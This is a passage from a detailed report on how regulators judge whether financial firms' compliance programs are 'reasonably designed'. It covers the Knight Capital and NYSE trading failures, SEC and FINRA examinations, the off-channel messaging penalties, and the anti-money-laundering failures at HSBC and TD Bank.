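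| Old code on live servers | No written protocol | Retesting after any change that affected the code |
| Accidents in progress | Engineers working on the live system | Guidance on when to disconnect from the market |
| Gaps in the controls | Reviews that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked | An assessment of whether Knight needed others |

The last row explains much of the rest. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance, business and technology staff concluded that the firm's controls satisfied it. They had checked that the controls worked as intended, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviewers did not consider this either, and they had to spend much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its controls, which left out a major trading desk until July 2012.

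An earlier accident might have prompted Knight to review its systems more broadly. In October 2011, the same desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test when trading resumed on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

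Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so Knight had a much stronger reason than any fine to prevent the accident. Its weak controls seem more like a failure to think about what its software might do than a calculated attempt to save money. This fits poorly with the theory behind duties to plan, which assumes that firms understand their own risks better than the government does. Knight had all the relevant information, but it was scattered among engineers, traders and compliance staff, and Knight did not bring it together in its reviews.

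### Industry standards under Regulation SCI

Unlike the market access rule, Regulation SCI treats the policies of exchanges and other covered institutions as reasonably designed if they are consistent with current industry standards, according to its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BakerHostetler's *SEC Adopts Rules to Improve Systems Compliance and Integrity* describes these standards as information technology practices from an authoritative source that are widely available to professionals in the financial sector. A firm may also comply in other ways.

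The provision lets a firm show before an accident that its program meets a standard written by someone else. An examiner can use the same standard instead of inventing one. But general standards may not cover the risks specific to a firm's business, as a recent case against the New York Stock Exchange suggests.

On the evening of January 23, 2023, the exchange's staff used its backup trading system during maintenance, then tried to shut it down but mistakenly sent the commands to the primary system, which was already off. An automated check of the backup system then failed. The staff attributed the failure to unfinished hardware work, which was part of the cause, and marked the check as resolved without investigating further or telling a supervisor. Both systems ran at the same time for part of the night, and stray data from the backup caused the primary system to treat the next morning's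 opening auctions as already complete for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities.

An opening auction gathers waiting orders and sets the day's first price, which the rest of the market uses as a reference. At 9:30 those 2,824 securities started trading without an auction. The first prices in 84 of them were far enough out of line to trigger automatic pauses, and thousands of trades that morning were canceled. At 9:48 the exchange told its members that all systems were operational. Its staff discovered at about 10:09 that some of the auctions had not happened.

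The SEC based its Regulation SCI charge against the New York Stock Exchange on a finding that the exchange had no written policy for monitoring whether opening auctions had taken place, not on the botched shutdown itself (*In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC*, 2026). Staff monitored only whether each security was open for trading, which it was. The exchange paid $9 million, according to the *New York Stock Exchange LLC* entry in NYU's enforcement database.

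A general technology standard is unlikely to require a check on opening auctions, so the exchange had to work out from its own business that it needed one. Industry standards can specify much of a sound program, such as backups and security testing, but the firm still has to find the risks specific to its business.

### Hindsight and fair notice

All five penalties described so far came from settled orders. The SEC and the firm negotiate the findings, the firm settles without admitting or denying them, and no judge tests whether the program was unreasonable. In the Marathon order, the SEC noted that its findings bind nobody else. Armstrong Teasdale's *Setting the Tone* interprets the SEC's position to mean that it will not enforce clauses in past settlements that forbade firms to dispute such findings in public, so firms may now be freer to do so.

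Critics of this system complain that firms learn what the standard requires only when the SEC penalizes one of them. They also complain of hindsight, because an investigator who knows how a control failed can always name a procedure that would have prevented the failure. The SEC pointed out, for instance, that a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have averted the event. But a large broker cannot double-check every step at which somebody could make a mistake.

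How strong each complaint is depends on the case. The SEC could hardly have judged Marathon by hindsight, because it knew of no leak. Marathon has a better argument that it lacked notice of what the SEC would require. A careful lawyer in 2020 could have predicted that the firm needed some procedure for creditors' committees, but would have found it harder to predict that it needed written assurances from the committees' advisers. The SEC had published the Ares order that May, three months before Marathon began talks about joining the committee, but that order concerned a seat on a company's board.

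Knight had fairer warning, because the market access rule specifically required controls tied to capital limits, other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing software, and the firm had already lost $7.5 million in a similar accident. The SEC also dated Knight's violation from July 2011, more than a year before the router failed, because it considered the controls inadequate all along. However, it brought the case only after the failure, so the order is weak evidence that an examiner would have objected to the same controls in advance.

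The SEC's answer on notice is that a firm's own business provides it, which follows from the agency's 2003 instruction that each adviser start from its own risks. Marathon joined several creditors' committees a year and could see what they involved. Dean and Burton add that section 204A is a statute, not merely a rule that an earlier SEC wrote. Dean used to help run the SEC unit that brings cases against asset managers, and worked on the Sound Point case there.

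This answer is convincing about which risks a firm has to address, but much less so about how much the firm has to do about each one. Ares and the SEC would have argued about the latter if they had gone to court, because Ares had a procedure for the right risk and the SEC thought Ares should have asked more people more questions.

Two recent lawsuits could have led a judge to rule on whether a program was reasonably designed, but both ended early. In 2023 the SEC sued Virtu, a large trading firm, under the section of the 1988 statute that applies to brokers. It alleged that nearly all employees at Virtu's brokerage businesses, including traders who dealt for the firm itself, could look up customers' trades, and that Virtu had told customers otherwise. In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case and said the parties needed to gather evidence on whether the safeguards were reasonably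 designed (Scharf 2024, *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit*). At the hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed there were no directly applicable precedents, even though Congress had created the duty 36 years earlier. Virtu settled in late 2025.

The other defendant was Silver Point Capital, an adviser that, like Marathon, invested in distressed debt and sat on creditors' committees. It separated the staff who handled private information from those who traded. The SEC alleged in December 2024 that a lawyer who represented the firm on a committee for Puerto Rico's debt had spoken to its traders without supervision while Silver Point bought $260 million of Puerto Rico bonds. The SEC acknowledged that it was "impossible to know" whether the lawyer, who had since died, had passed anything on. Silver Point replied that the lawyer's professional duties were enough protection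 and that it had no reason to chaperone its own counsel. According to Dean and Burton, this was the first standalone section 204A case to reach litigation. The SEC announced its dismissal on April 4, 2025, before the court ruled on any of these points.

The Silver Point case shows why standalone violations are useful and why they are hard to prove. Misuse of inside information may leave no trace, so a regulator that had to prove it would often be unable to act. But when a firm contests the charge, the SEC has to persuade a court that a control was unreasonable without pointing to anything that went wrong. Dean and Burton think this may often make such cases harder to litigate. If judges treat reasonable design as a question that needs evidence, as the Virtu judge did, a firm can also expect a long and expensive case. A firm with billions under management will usually find it easier to settle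 for $1 million or $2 million.

### Standalone cases in 2025 and 2026

Paul Atkins, who became chairman of the SEC in 2025, shares some of the critics' concerns. He has said that the agency has "put a stop to regulation by enforcement", according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In fiscal year 2025 the SEC brought 303 new enforcement actions, not counting follow-on proceedings. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* reports that this was 29.7 percent fewer than the year before and the lowest number since at least 2013. This total includes all kinds of cases, so it does not show how far compliance cases have declined.

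Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found the same philosophy in the speeches of the three people who led the SEC's enforcement division within twelve months. In February 2026 the director, Margaret Ryan, said that breaches of duties such as those of investment advisers were not necessarily as serious as fraud, and that many of them should not lead to cases. She also described a middle ground, which Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Enforcement Director's First Public Remarks Signal Greater Emphasis on Due Process* took to mean that the SEC would go easier on technical violations, particularly those without clear harm, risk to the market or improper benefit. In March an acting director, Waldon, said that the division was not looking for firms that make an honest mistake, fix it, improve their controls and help the investors they have harmed. In May the next director,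 David Woodcock, also stressed fraud and some tolerance for honest mistakes, according to *SEC's Enforcement Director Delivers First Public Remarks* (Magee and Kernisky, 2026).

The SEC still pursues cases about policies. When it settled with Virtu, it dropped fraud claims that had survived a motion to dismiss, but it kept the claim about inadequate policies and collected $2.5 million, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The case against the New York Stock Exchange followed in March 2026, and McGuireWoods reports that senior officials discussed it at a conference as one of their notable matters.

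But Virtu had allegedly misled its customers, and the exchange had disrupted trading across the market. A firm like Marathon, with a gap in its policies and no known harm, probably faces less risk of SEC enforcement today than in 2024, although section 204A has not changed. If the SEC now waits for harm or market disruption before it acts, firms will get fewer surprises, but the SEC will be using a preventive power mostly after harm has occurred.

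## What examiners and enforcers found inside securities firms

Few advisers or brokers face a published case like Marathon's or Knight's. Most encounter the "reasonably designed" standard in an examination, which often ends with a private letter listing what the firm should fix. The SEC publishes its penalties firm by firm but describes its examiners' findings only in general terms. One of its fuller accounts is a November 2020 alert about advisers' compliance programs. A separate series of enforcement cases, about employees who did business by text message, shows how far staff at the largest firms departed from a clear written policy.

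### How an examination runs

An SEC examination usually begins with an announcement and a request for documents. Firms generally have two weeks to produce the first batch, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026), which summarizes a handbook the SEC's examiners published that month. Firms can ask for an extension or deliver the documents in stages. The examiners want the compliance manual and the records that following it should have produced. If the manual requires compliance staff to approve employees' personal trades in advance, for example, examiners can ask for the approvals and compare them with the trades.

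Examiners then interview staff, by video or at the firm's offices. They hold an exit conference to discuss possible deficiencies, where the firm can clear up misunderstandings. The handbook tells examiners to bring "an accessible and collaborative mindset, not an adversarial one", as quoted in WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026). WilmerHale found little in the handbook that would be new to the industry.

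If examiners find problems, they send the firm a deficiency letter, which it typically has 30 days to answer. The letter carries no fine and is not a legal finding that the firm broke the law. But examiners use it to guide their next visit, and a firm that has not fixed the problems by then may face an enforcement action, according to Hedgeweek. Examiners can also refer a serious matter, such as suspected fraud, directly to the SEC's enforcement division, which decides whether to investigate.

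FINRA examines brokers in much the same way. It visits every broker at least once every four years and the riskier ones more often. Brokers and their staff must hand over the records it asks for, and FINRA can expel those who refuse. It can close an examination without action, send a nonpublic cautionary letter, or refer the matter to its own enforcement staff.

### How many firms the SEC reaches

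The SEC examined 2,362 investment advisers in fiscal year 2023, about 15 percent of those registered, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private funds' assets exceed banks'*. It expected to examine 14 percent in each of the next two years. In fiscal year 2002, just before it proposed the compliance rules, it examined about 20 percent. The SEC now examines about 50 percent more advisers than it did then, but the number of advisers has doubled.

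The SEC examines 15 percent of advisers a year, which would mean an examination every six to seven years on average if it chose firms at random. It chooses them by risk, so it examines some often and others wait much longer. Brokers are examined more often than advisers. According to the same figures, 49 percent of brokers had an examination in 2023, but the SEC itself examined only 344, roughly a tenth of the industry. FINRA and other self-regulatory organizations presumably conducted most of the other examinations.

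Coverage has probably fallen since. Morgan Lewis (2025) reported that in May 2025 the SEC predicted a significant decline in the share of advisers and brokers it would examine. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) found that about 18 percent of the agency's employees left during fiscal year 2025, most with a financial incentive to go. For fiscal year 2027 the SEC asked Congress for $468.5 million for examinations, less than in 2026. A lawyer interviewed for Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) thought newly registered advisers might wait longer for their first review.

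The SEC (2026) said its examiners are responsible for more than 34,000 firms and other registrants, and it kept advisers' compliance programs among its examination priorities for the coming year. Morgan Lewis expects more examinations by correspondence. That would save time but make it harder to catch programs that exist only on paper, because their documents look fine.

### What the 2020 alert described

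On November 19, 2020, the SEC's examination office published a risk alert about rule 206(4)-7, the compliance rule for advisers. Weaknesses under this rule were among those examiners cited most often, and the alert sorted them into six areas, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCIE Issues Risk Alert Regarding Advisers Act Compliance Rule* (2020).

**Some advisers gave compliance too few resources.** Some chief compliance officers had so many other duties, at the adviser or at outside firms, that they did not seem to have time for compliance. Other advisers had grown larger or more complex without hiring more compliance staff or buying adequate technology. Staff at some firms were too stretched to carry out the annual review or give examiners the required records on time.

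**Officers without authority.** Some advisers did not let their compliance officer see reports of unusual trades or contracts with important clients. At others, the officer had little contact with senior managers and so knew little about the firm's strategy and transactions.

Some advisers told examiners that they had done the annual reviews of their compliance programs but could produce no evidence of them. Others left major parts of the business out of their reviews, such as how they calculated fees or oversaw the outside managers they recommended to clients.

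Examiners found advisers that did not follow their own policies. Some did not give employees the training their manuals required, test their fee calculations, or check client accounts as often as they had promised. Such failures still lead to penalties when clients are affected. In October 2026 the SEC settled with Snowden Capital Advisors, which managed about $8.9 billion. Snowden had policies against contract clauses that could mislead clients into thinking they had given up their legal rights, but it never removed those clauses from its client agreements. Snowden paid about $365,000 over this and its poor disclosure of conflicts of interest, according to Morrison Foerster.

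Some manuals contained outdated or wrong information about the firm. Some advisers had bought ready-made policies and left in material that had nothing to do with their business.

Some advisers had no written policies and relied on informal habits. Others used the manual of an affiliated company, such as a broker, which did not fit an adviser's work. Advisers with their own written policies also had gaps, for example on protecting client assets or keeping the business running in an emergency.

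An examiner with some knowledge of the firm could find the outdated and missing policies by reading the manual. But the examiner would have to ask for records and talk to staff to learn that the compliance officer had two other jobs, or that nobody had tested the fees since the firm wrote the procedure for testing them.

The SEC carried out 2,950 examinations of all kinds in fiscal year 2020, according to Greenberg Traurig, but it did not say in the alert how many advisers had each weakness or how serious the cases were. A missing training record and a compliance officer shut out of the business by executives could both count as deficiencies. The law firm Proskauer pointed out that the alert listed no new types of deficiency and did not suggest that weaknesses were widespread among advisers.

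Even a published rate would have been hard to interpret. Examiners pick riskier firms, so the advisers they visit probably have worse programs than average, but examiners also see only a sample of each firm's records and can miss a lot. Estimating how many programs work would require examining randomly chosen firms. The alert is good evidence that all six kinds of failure occur, and that examiners were still finding them about sixteen years after advisers had to comply with the rule.

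### What FINRA still finds

FINRA publishes a longer report on its findings every year. One edition, FINRA (2025), covers brokers' anti-money-laundering programs, record-keeping, handling of customer orders and protection of customer assets, among other subjects. Its findings come from recent examinations, market surveillance, investigations and enforcement cases, and include some that FINRA first reported in earlier years and still sees.

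FINRA's reports still include a chapter on the market access rule, thirteen years after Knight's accident. Its reports from the early 2020s described brokers that had set unreasonable capital or credit limits, and brokers that relied on an outside vendor's controls without understanding how they worked. Knight had a similar problem, a limit that could not block an order. These brokers could have shown an inspector their controls, but the controls would not necessarily have stopped a bad order.

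FINRA does not give failure rates either. It chooses topics that will interest the most firms and reports selected findings on each, so a problem's appearance in the report does not show how common it is or whether it is getting worse. FINRA has pursued such problems more steadily than the SEC. Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, warns brokers that one weak part can undermine a whole supervisory program.

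### The ban on business by text message

Brokers must keep the business messages they send and receive, generally for three years, so that regulators can read them. Advisers have a narrower version of this duty. A firm can automatically save company email, but it normally cannot access messages on an employee's own phone. The large firms therefore prohibited staff from discussing business on personal apps. Employees did it anyway, mainly through WhatsApp and ordinary text messages, according to Finance Magnates. Regulators call these messages off-channel communications.

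By December 2018, SEC examiners had noticed messaging apps spreading among advisers and published an alert suggesting ways to control their use. But the big cases grew out of investigations into other matters. The SEC had asked JPMorgan's US brokerage for records in several inquiries, and the firm had often failed to search its employees' own phones. In December 2021 the brokerage paid the SEC $125 million and admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020, employees across the firm had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email. They included managing directors and other senior supervisors whose job was to enforce the firm's ban on doing so.

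The SEC then turned to other firms, which collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their bankers and traders. In September 2022, 16 firms settled for more than $1.1 billion in total. Eight banking groups, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, paid $125 million each. In August 2024, 26 more firms agreed to pay a total of $392.75 million. A-Team Insight reported that the SEC had again found pervasive use of unapproved apps by senior managers and supervisors as well as their staff. The last large group, 12 firms, settled in January 2025, a week before the change of administration.

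The SEC reported that it brought a total of 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties from fiscal year 2022 onward, in a release on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Some actions covered several affiliated companies, so the number of firms is higher. The US commodities regulator fined many of the same firms separately.

These cases are better evidence about conduct than the Marathon or Ares orders. The firms in the 2021 and 2022 settlements admitted the facts, which is unusual in a settled order, and the SEC had the messages. Employees also broke a rule whose design left little to argue about. The ban was clear, they knew about it, and many had certified that they were complying.

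The firms had not found a good way to check whether employees were obeying the ban, however. Software that scans company email cannot read a conversation that has moved to WhatsApp, though it may catch an email asking a colleague to continue by text. Firms therefore depended heavily on employees' assurances and on supervisors. A trader who received business texts from a supervisor had good reason to think the firm did not take the ban seriously. Employees probably also texted for convenience, since a banker who refused to answer a client's text might annoy the client.

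### What the firms changed

The 2022 settlements required firms to hire compliance consultants, who reviewed the firms' policies on keeping messages from personal phones and their methods for dealing with employees who broke the rules. Many firms gave staff versions of text messaging and WhatsApp that save a copy of each message, so they could answer clients without breaking the rules. Some also punished employees. Morgan Stanley docked the pay of staff who had used unapproved apps, in some cases by more than $1 million.

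Firms also began to report themselves. The SEC's enforcement director at the time singled out several of the 26 firms in the August 2024 group for coming forward before the SEC started investigating them. The next month the SEC charged Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, but imposed no penalty. The bank had reported itself, cooperated and improved its controls.

Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the cases increased firms' efforts to comply. This is very plausible, since a firm that saw competitors pay $125 million each had a strong reason to spend money on compliance. But buying better software does not prove that employees have stopped texting off-channel. If a firm detects fewer violations, its employees may be committing fewer or hiding them better, and it cannot tell which without the messages it failed to capture.

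### Whether the missing messages harmed investors

The SEC's current leaders think the agency spent too much effort on these cases. In its release on fiscal year 2025, the SEC grouped them with some cases about crypto firms and securities dealers, and said the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had brought investors no benefit or protection. It called them a misallocation of resources and evidence of a bias toward bringing many cases. Chairman Paul Atkins had already criticized record-keeping cases for using resources "not commensurate with any measure of investor harm", according to Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Trends in the First Six Months*.

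This is partly right. The SEC obtained a large number of messages from personal phones, and in the settlements it charged the firms with failing to keep records and supervise staff, not with fraud found in the messages. If bankers had mostly used WhatsApp to cheat clients, a search this large should have found some evidence of it. The penalties were also very large for violations that had cost no identified investor any money. JPMorgan paid more than 300 times as much as Snowden, whose clients were affected.

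The other side argues that record-keeping rules exist so that regulators can find harm. Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, argues more broadly in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that a policy of concentrating on fraud departs from the SEC's history, because the agency has enforced preventive requirements for decades. The SEC had also found that the missing records impeded its investigations. JPMorgan acknowledged that it had deprived the SEC of evidence, in some instances permanently. Nobody can show whether the lost messages would have revealed fraud.

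The objection is stronger against the size of the penalties than against bringing cases at all. If a regulator penalized missing records only after proving harm, dishonest employees would have a reason to keep their worst conversations off the record. But the SEC could have made that point with fewer cases or smaller fines. Whichever side is right about harm, the cases showed that employees at dozens of major firms had disregarded their firms' written policies for years, and that the firms' controls had not stopped them.

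### The retreat in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Uyeda told a conference of investment advisers that the SEC would no longer prioritize cases involving only off-channel messages. He said the enforcement division was pursuing people who were causing harm or were very likely to cause it (Nicodemus, 2026). The record-keeping rules have not changed.

The effect on penalties is clear. The SEC (2026) reported in November that it obtained $343 million in civil penalties from all its cases in fiscal year 2026. On a single day in August 2024, the 26 firms that settled over messaging had agreed to pay more than that. The SEC also brought 235 new actions in fiscal year 2026, not counting follow-on proceedings, down from 303 the year before.

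Some firms that settled earlier now feel they got a bad deal. Apex objected that the SEC had later asked for much less demanding undertakings from other firms facing similar charges, according to Global Relay's *Off-channel communications*. Undertakings are the promises about future compliance that a firm makes when it settles. Settlements are difficult to reopen, though. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to modify an earlier settlement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026).

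Firms would still take a risk if they relaxed their controls. The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a penalty, and a later commission could return to tougher enforcement. When the next presidential term begins in January 2029, the SEC could still penalize a firm for messages that its employees fail to save today.

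## Bank anti-money-laundering programs and their largest failures

The SEC did not identify any investor harmed by the missing messages. The harm is much clearer when a bank's anti-money-laundering program fails, because police sometimes find the criminals who used the bank. Drug traffickers and other launderers moved hundreds of millions of dollars through HSBC and TD Bank, and both banks admitted that their programs had been inadequate. Federal examiners had been recording weaknesses at both banks for years.

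### The five parts of a bank's program

Since 1987, banks' anti-money-laundering programs have needed four parts: internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. In 2016 the Treasury's FinCEN added a fifth, customer checks. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank goes through the five parts one by one.

The internal controls must detect suspicious transactions and get them reported. The bank's own auditors or an outside firm can do the independent testing. FinCEN requires the responsible officer to have authority, independence and resources, not just the title. Training must cover compliance staff and the relevant branch staff, who meet the customers. The customer checks require a bank to learn enough about each customer's business to know what activity to expect, and then watch for activity that doesn't fit.

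The program must produce two main kinds of report. A bank must file a currency transaction report within 15 days when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, and the report must name the person who carried out the transaction. A clerk can follow this rule, but deciding when to file a suspicious activity report requires judgment and accounts for most of a program's cost and difficulty.

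### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

Suppose a computer repair shop in New Jersey tells its bank to expect about $20,000 a month, mostly in card payments. One week, someone deposits $9,000 in cash into the shop's account every day from Monday to Friday, each time at a different branch. Over the weekend, several people withdraw the money from cash machines in Colombia. No single deposit is large enough for a currency report. The fifth deposit might lead to a suspicious activity report as follows:

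1. The bank's systems give the deposit a transaction code. The monitoring software checks only the codes that the bank has told it to check.
2. The software applies a set of rules, called scenarios. One of them looks for more than $40,000 in cash deposits within five business days. Friday's deposit brings the total to $45,000, and the software generates an alert.
3. An analyst compares the alert with what the bank knows about the customer. A repair shop has no obvious reason to take in so much cash or to spend it in Colombia, so the analyst refers the case for investigation.
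4. An investigator checks who made the deposits, looks for related accounts and considers innocent explanations. The bank must report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is criminal, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose. It does not need proof.
5. The bank files the report with FinCEN, generally within 30 days of first detecting the facts, and law enforcement agencies can then use it. The bank also decides whether to restrict or close the account.

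The bank chooses the codes, the scenarios and the thresholds, and each choice affects its costs. If it lowers the cash threshold from $40,000 to $20,000, it will catch more launderers but also generate many more alerts about honest shopkeepers, which it must pay analysts to read. To find out whether a threshold is too high, a bank can examine a sample of transactions just below it and count how many it should have reported. A bank that skips this test avoids paying for both the test and the review of any extra alerts the test would have justified.

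### HSBC and the rating for Mexico

HSBC's American bank processed dollar payments for HSBC affiliates in other countries. Senator Carl Levin explained in *Levin Opening Statement* (2012) that global banks use their US affiliates this way because dollars are accepted internationally. The American bank gave each country a risk rating, and its software did not monitor wire transfers from customers in countries rated lower risk.

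From at least 2006 to 2009, HSBC Bank USA gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, despite ample evidence that drug cartels laundered money there. Federal prosecutors said in December 2012 that the bank had therefore failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers and more than $9.4 billion in purchases of US banknotes from HSBC Mexico. Mexican and Colombian traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank.

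The bank also had too few compliance staff. Its executives had frozen compliance staffing to cut costs, and by early 2010 it had about 17,000 unreviewed alerts. It had 92 full-time anti-money-laundering employees in January 2010 and about 880 by May 2012, when it was under investigation.

The bank's supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that oversees national banks. According to Fox Business' *Regulator Let HSBC Woes 'Fester'*, a Senate subcommittee found that OCC examiners had identified the problems over six years, but that the agency took no strong action until it learned that two law enforcement agencies were investigating. A 2003 order had already required HSBC to repair its program, and the OCC lifted that order in 2006.

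The delay was partly due to how the OCC graded banks. It had treated money laundering controls largely as a consumer compliance issue, separate from the ratings of management and financial soundness that bank executives cared about most. The OCC told the Senate that it would now presume that serious deficiencies in these controls should lower a bank's management rating, and that it would respond faster when examiners raised several concerns about the same bank (OCC 2012). Until then, examiners could record repeated problems without anyone at the agency having to decide whether the whole program had failed.

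HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. Prosecutors charged it but deferred the prosecution for five years, on condition that it repair its program under an independent monitor. In 2015 the monitor found that HSBC was progressing too slowly, particularly on its culture and compliance technology. The agreement expired in December 2017, and prosecutors had the charges dismissed. HSBC needed years to repair the program, even with a monitor, almost 900 staff and a pending criminal case.

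### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In 2013 it paid the OCC and FinCEN $37.5 million for failing to report on time about $900 million in suspicious transactions that were part of a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. Eleven years later it pleaded guilty to the charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024). According to the charges, parts of its program "appeared adequate on paper". It had a qualified officer, written policies and some working controls.

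TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat, a policy the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 percent. In 2019 the global head of the program emailed a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget hardly changed. In their annual self-assessments, both the global head and the US officer listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment. FinCEN found that TD had spent an order of magnitude less than comparable banks.

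TD saved much of this money by not monitoring transactions. Its software excluded most checks, transfers between TD accounts and virtually all domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers that Americans use for wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD did not monitor 92 percent of its transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total value. Most of these transactions were probably legitimate, since they included so many ordinary payments, but TD could not know which ones were not. It had not systematically reviewed since 2008 whether the exclusions were still justified.

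The bank monitored some other transactions in name only. In 2017 it began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged transfers totaling at least $9,000 or $10,000 within five days. TD customers could send only $10,000 a month by Zelle, so the scenarios almost never applied. In July 2021 the bank's executives told the OCC that it was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was true, but it could easily have satisfied an examiner who did not ask about the thresholds.

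### Who knew about TD's weaknesses

Many people inside TD knew about the gaps. Staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments in 2012, and a senior manager refused. An employee raised the issue again in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 a manager called the bank an "easy target" in a chat with a colleague. The bank's internal auditors, the OCC and three outside consultants all recorded related problems.

| Year | Who raised it | What they found | What TD did |
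|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | OCC | No adequate procedure for adding scenarios as risks changed | Had no such procedure until late 2021 |
| 2015 | OCC | High-risk customers needed closer monitoring | Started a project in 2016, then shelved it, partly because of its cost |
| 2018 | OCC | Delayed technology projects lay behind nearly all of the program's outstanding problems | Finished a software upgrade in December 2019, more than two years late |
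| 2018 | Internal audit | The software used an outdated list of high-risk countries | Approved only changes that would not add alerts |
| 2020 | Internal audit | Half of the required scenario reviews had been outstanding for three years | Had still not resolved the findings a year later |

The OCC therefore knew for more than a decade that TD had trouble keeping its monitoring up to date. It seems to have learned much later how many transactions the software missed. FinCEN found that managers had not told any of the bank's regulators about these gaps. In August 2023, while preparing to replace the software, TD realized the new system would cover far more transactions. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference over the next six months, but the bank began to act only after a regulator found out.

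A bank can put off a correction for years by reporting that it is under way. TD told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing new monitoring scenarios for high-risk customers, but it never put them into use. A plan is a reasonable answer to an examiner's first finding, since new software takes time. By the third year, the OCC needed to see the scenarios working or penalize the bank for their absence, but it took no further public enforcement action over the program until October 2024.

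TD's organization added to the delay. The US officer was legally responsible for the program, but the head of its technology reported to the global chief in Canada. The bank froze changes to its scenarios during the software upgrade and again while it prepared to replace the system, so planned improvements repeatedly delayed fixes. Internal auditors checked whether some controls existed but not whether staff used them properly. Their reports to the board's audit committee generally failed to highlight findings about money laundering.

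Managers sometimes decided not to look for high-risk customers. In 2019 a committee of senior executives learned that the bank had never given a risk score to 1.6 million customers. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against a special effort to score them, partly because the work would compete with other projects, and discussed agreeing on what to tell regulators.

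### The launderers and the penalties

Three money laundering networks moved about $670 million through TD. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, moved more than $470 million, mostly as cash that he and others carried into branches. He gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank failed to name Sze as the person making the transactions in more than 500 currency reports, which covered over $400 million. In 2011, TD had switched off a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time, and it left the scenario off for more than a decade.

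Branch staff noticed Sze's network and reported it internally. A manager told them they did not need to report these customers again for six months, because the bank was already investigating. Some employees concluded that the compliance department had approved the activity. A second network, posing as a jewelry business, moved nearly $120 million before TD reported it. In the third scheme, five TD employees helped launder about $39 million for people who withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia.

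On October 10, 2024, TD became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Its holding company pleaded guilty to causing the failures in the bank's anti-money-laundering program and currency reports. The Justice Department collected about $1.89 billion, and three regulators imposed further penalties, including $1.3 billion from FinCEN. After the agencies credited some payments against others, the total was about $3.1 billion, more than the roughly $2.3 billion that TD's US bank earned in 2023.

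The OCC also found that TD's program had not been "reasonably designed", according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The OCC fined the bank $450 million, but its other sanctions may matter more to the bank. It prohibited TD's US banks from holding more total assets than they held on September 30, 2024 (OCC, 2024). If they miss the deadlines for repairing the program, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year. Before paying a dividend, the board must also justify to the OCC its spending on the repairs.

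TD failed because it kept growing while it held compliance spending flat, and these sanctions address that directly. A manager setting next year's budget can easily discount a fine that arrives ten years later, but a bank that cannot grow until it fixes its program has a reason to hurry. TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, when it was already under investigation. The OCC might have obtained the same result much earlier if it had threatened in 2018 to limit TD's growth.

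### Counting reports instead of crimes

A bank can count its alerts, its suspicious activity reports and the days it took to file them, but not the laundering it prevented, because a criminal who decides to avoid a bank leaves no record there. The available counts are also hard to interpret. If a bank files twice as many reports as last year, it may have attracted more criminals, become better at catching them, or started reporting customers who had done nothing wrong.

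TD's managers tracked the backlog of unread alerts with a color code, which turned green in 2020 after the bank hired more staff. The backlog did not include suspicious transactions that the software had failed to flag. For years, when TD adjusted the scenarios that trigger alerts, it focused on the share of alerts that led to a report. A bank can raise that share by finding more crime or by deleting the scenarios that produce the most false alarms. TD added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine.

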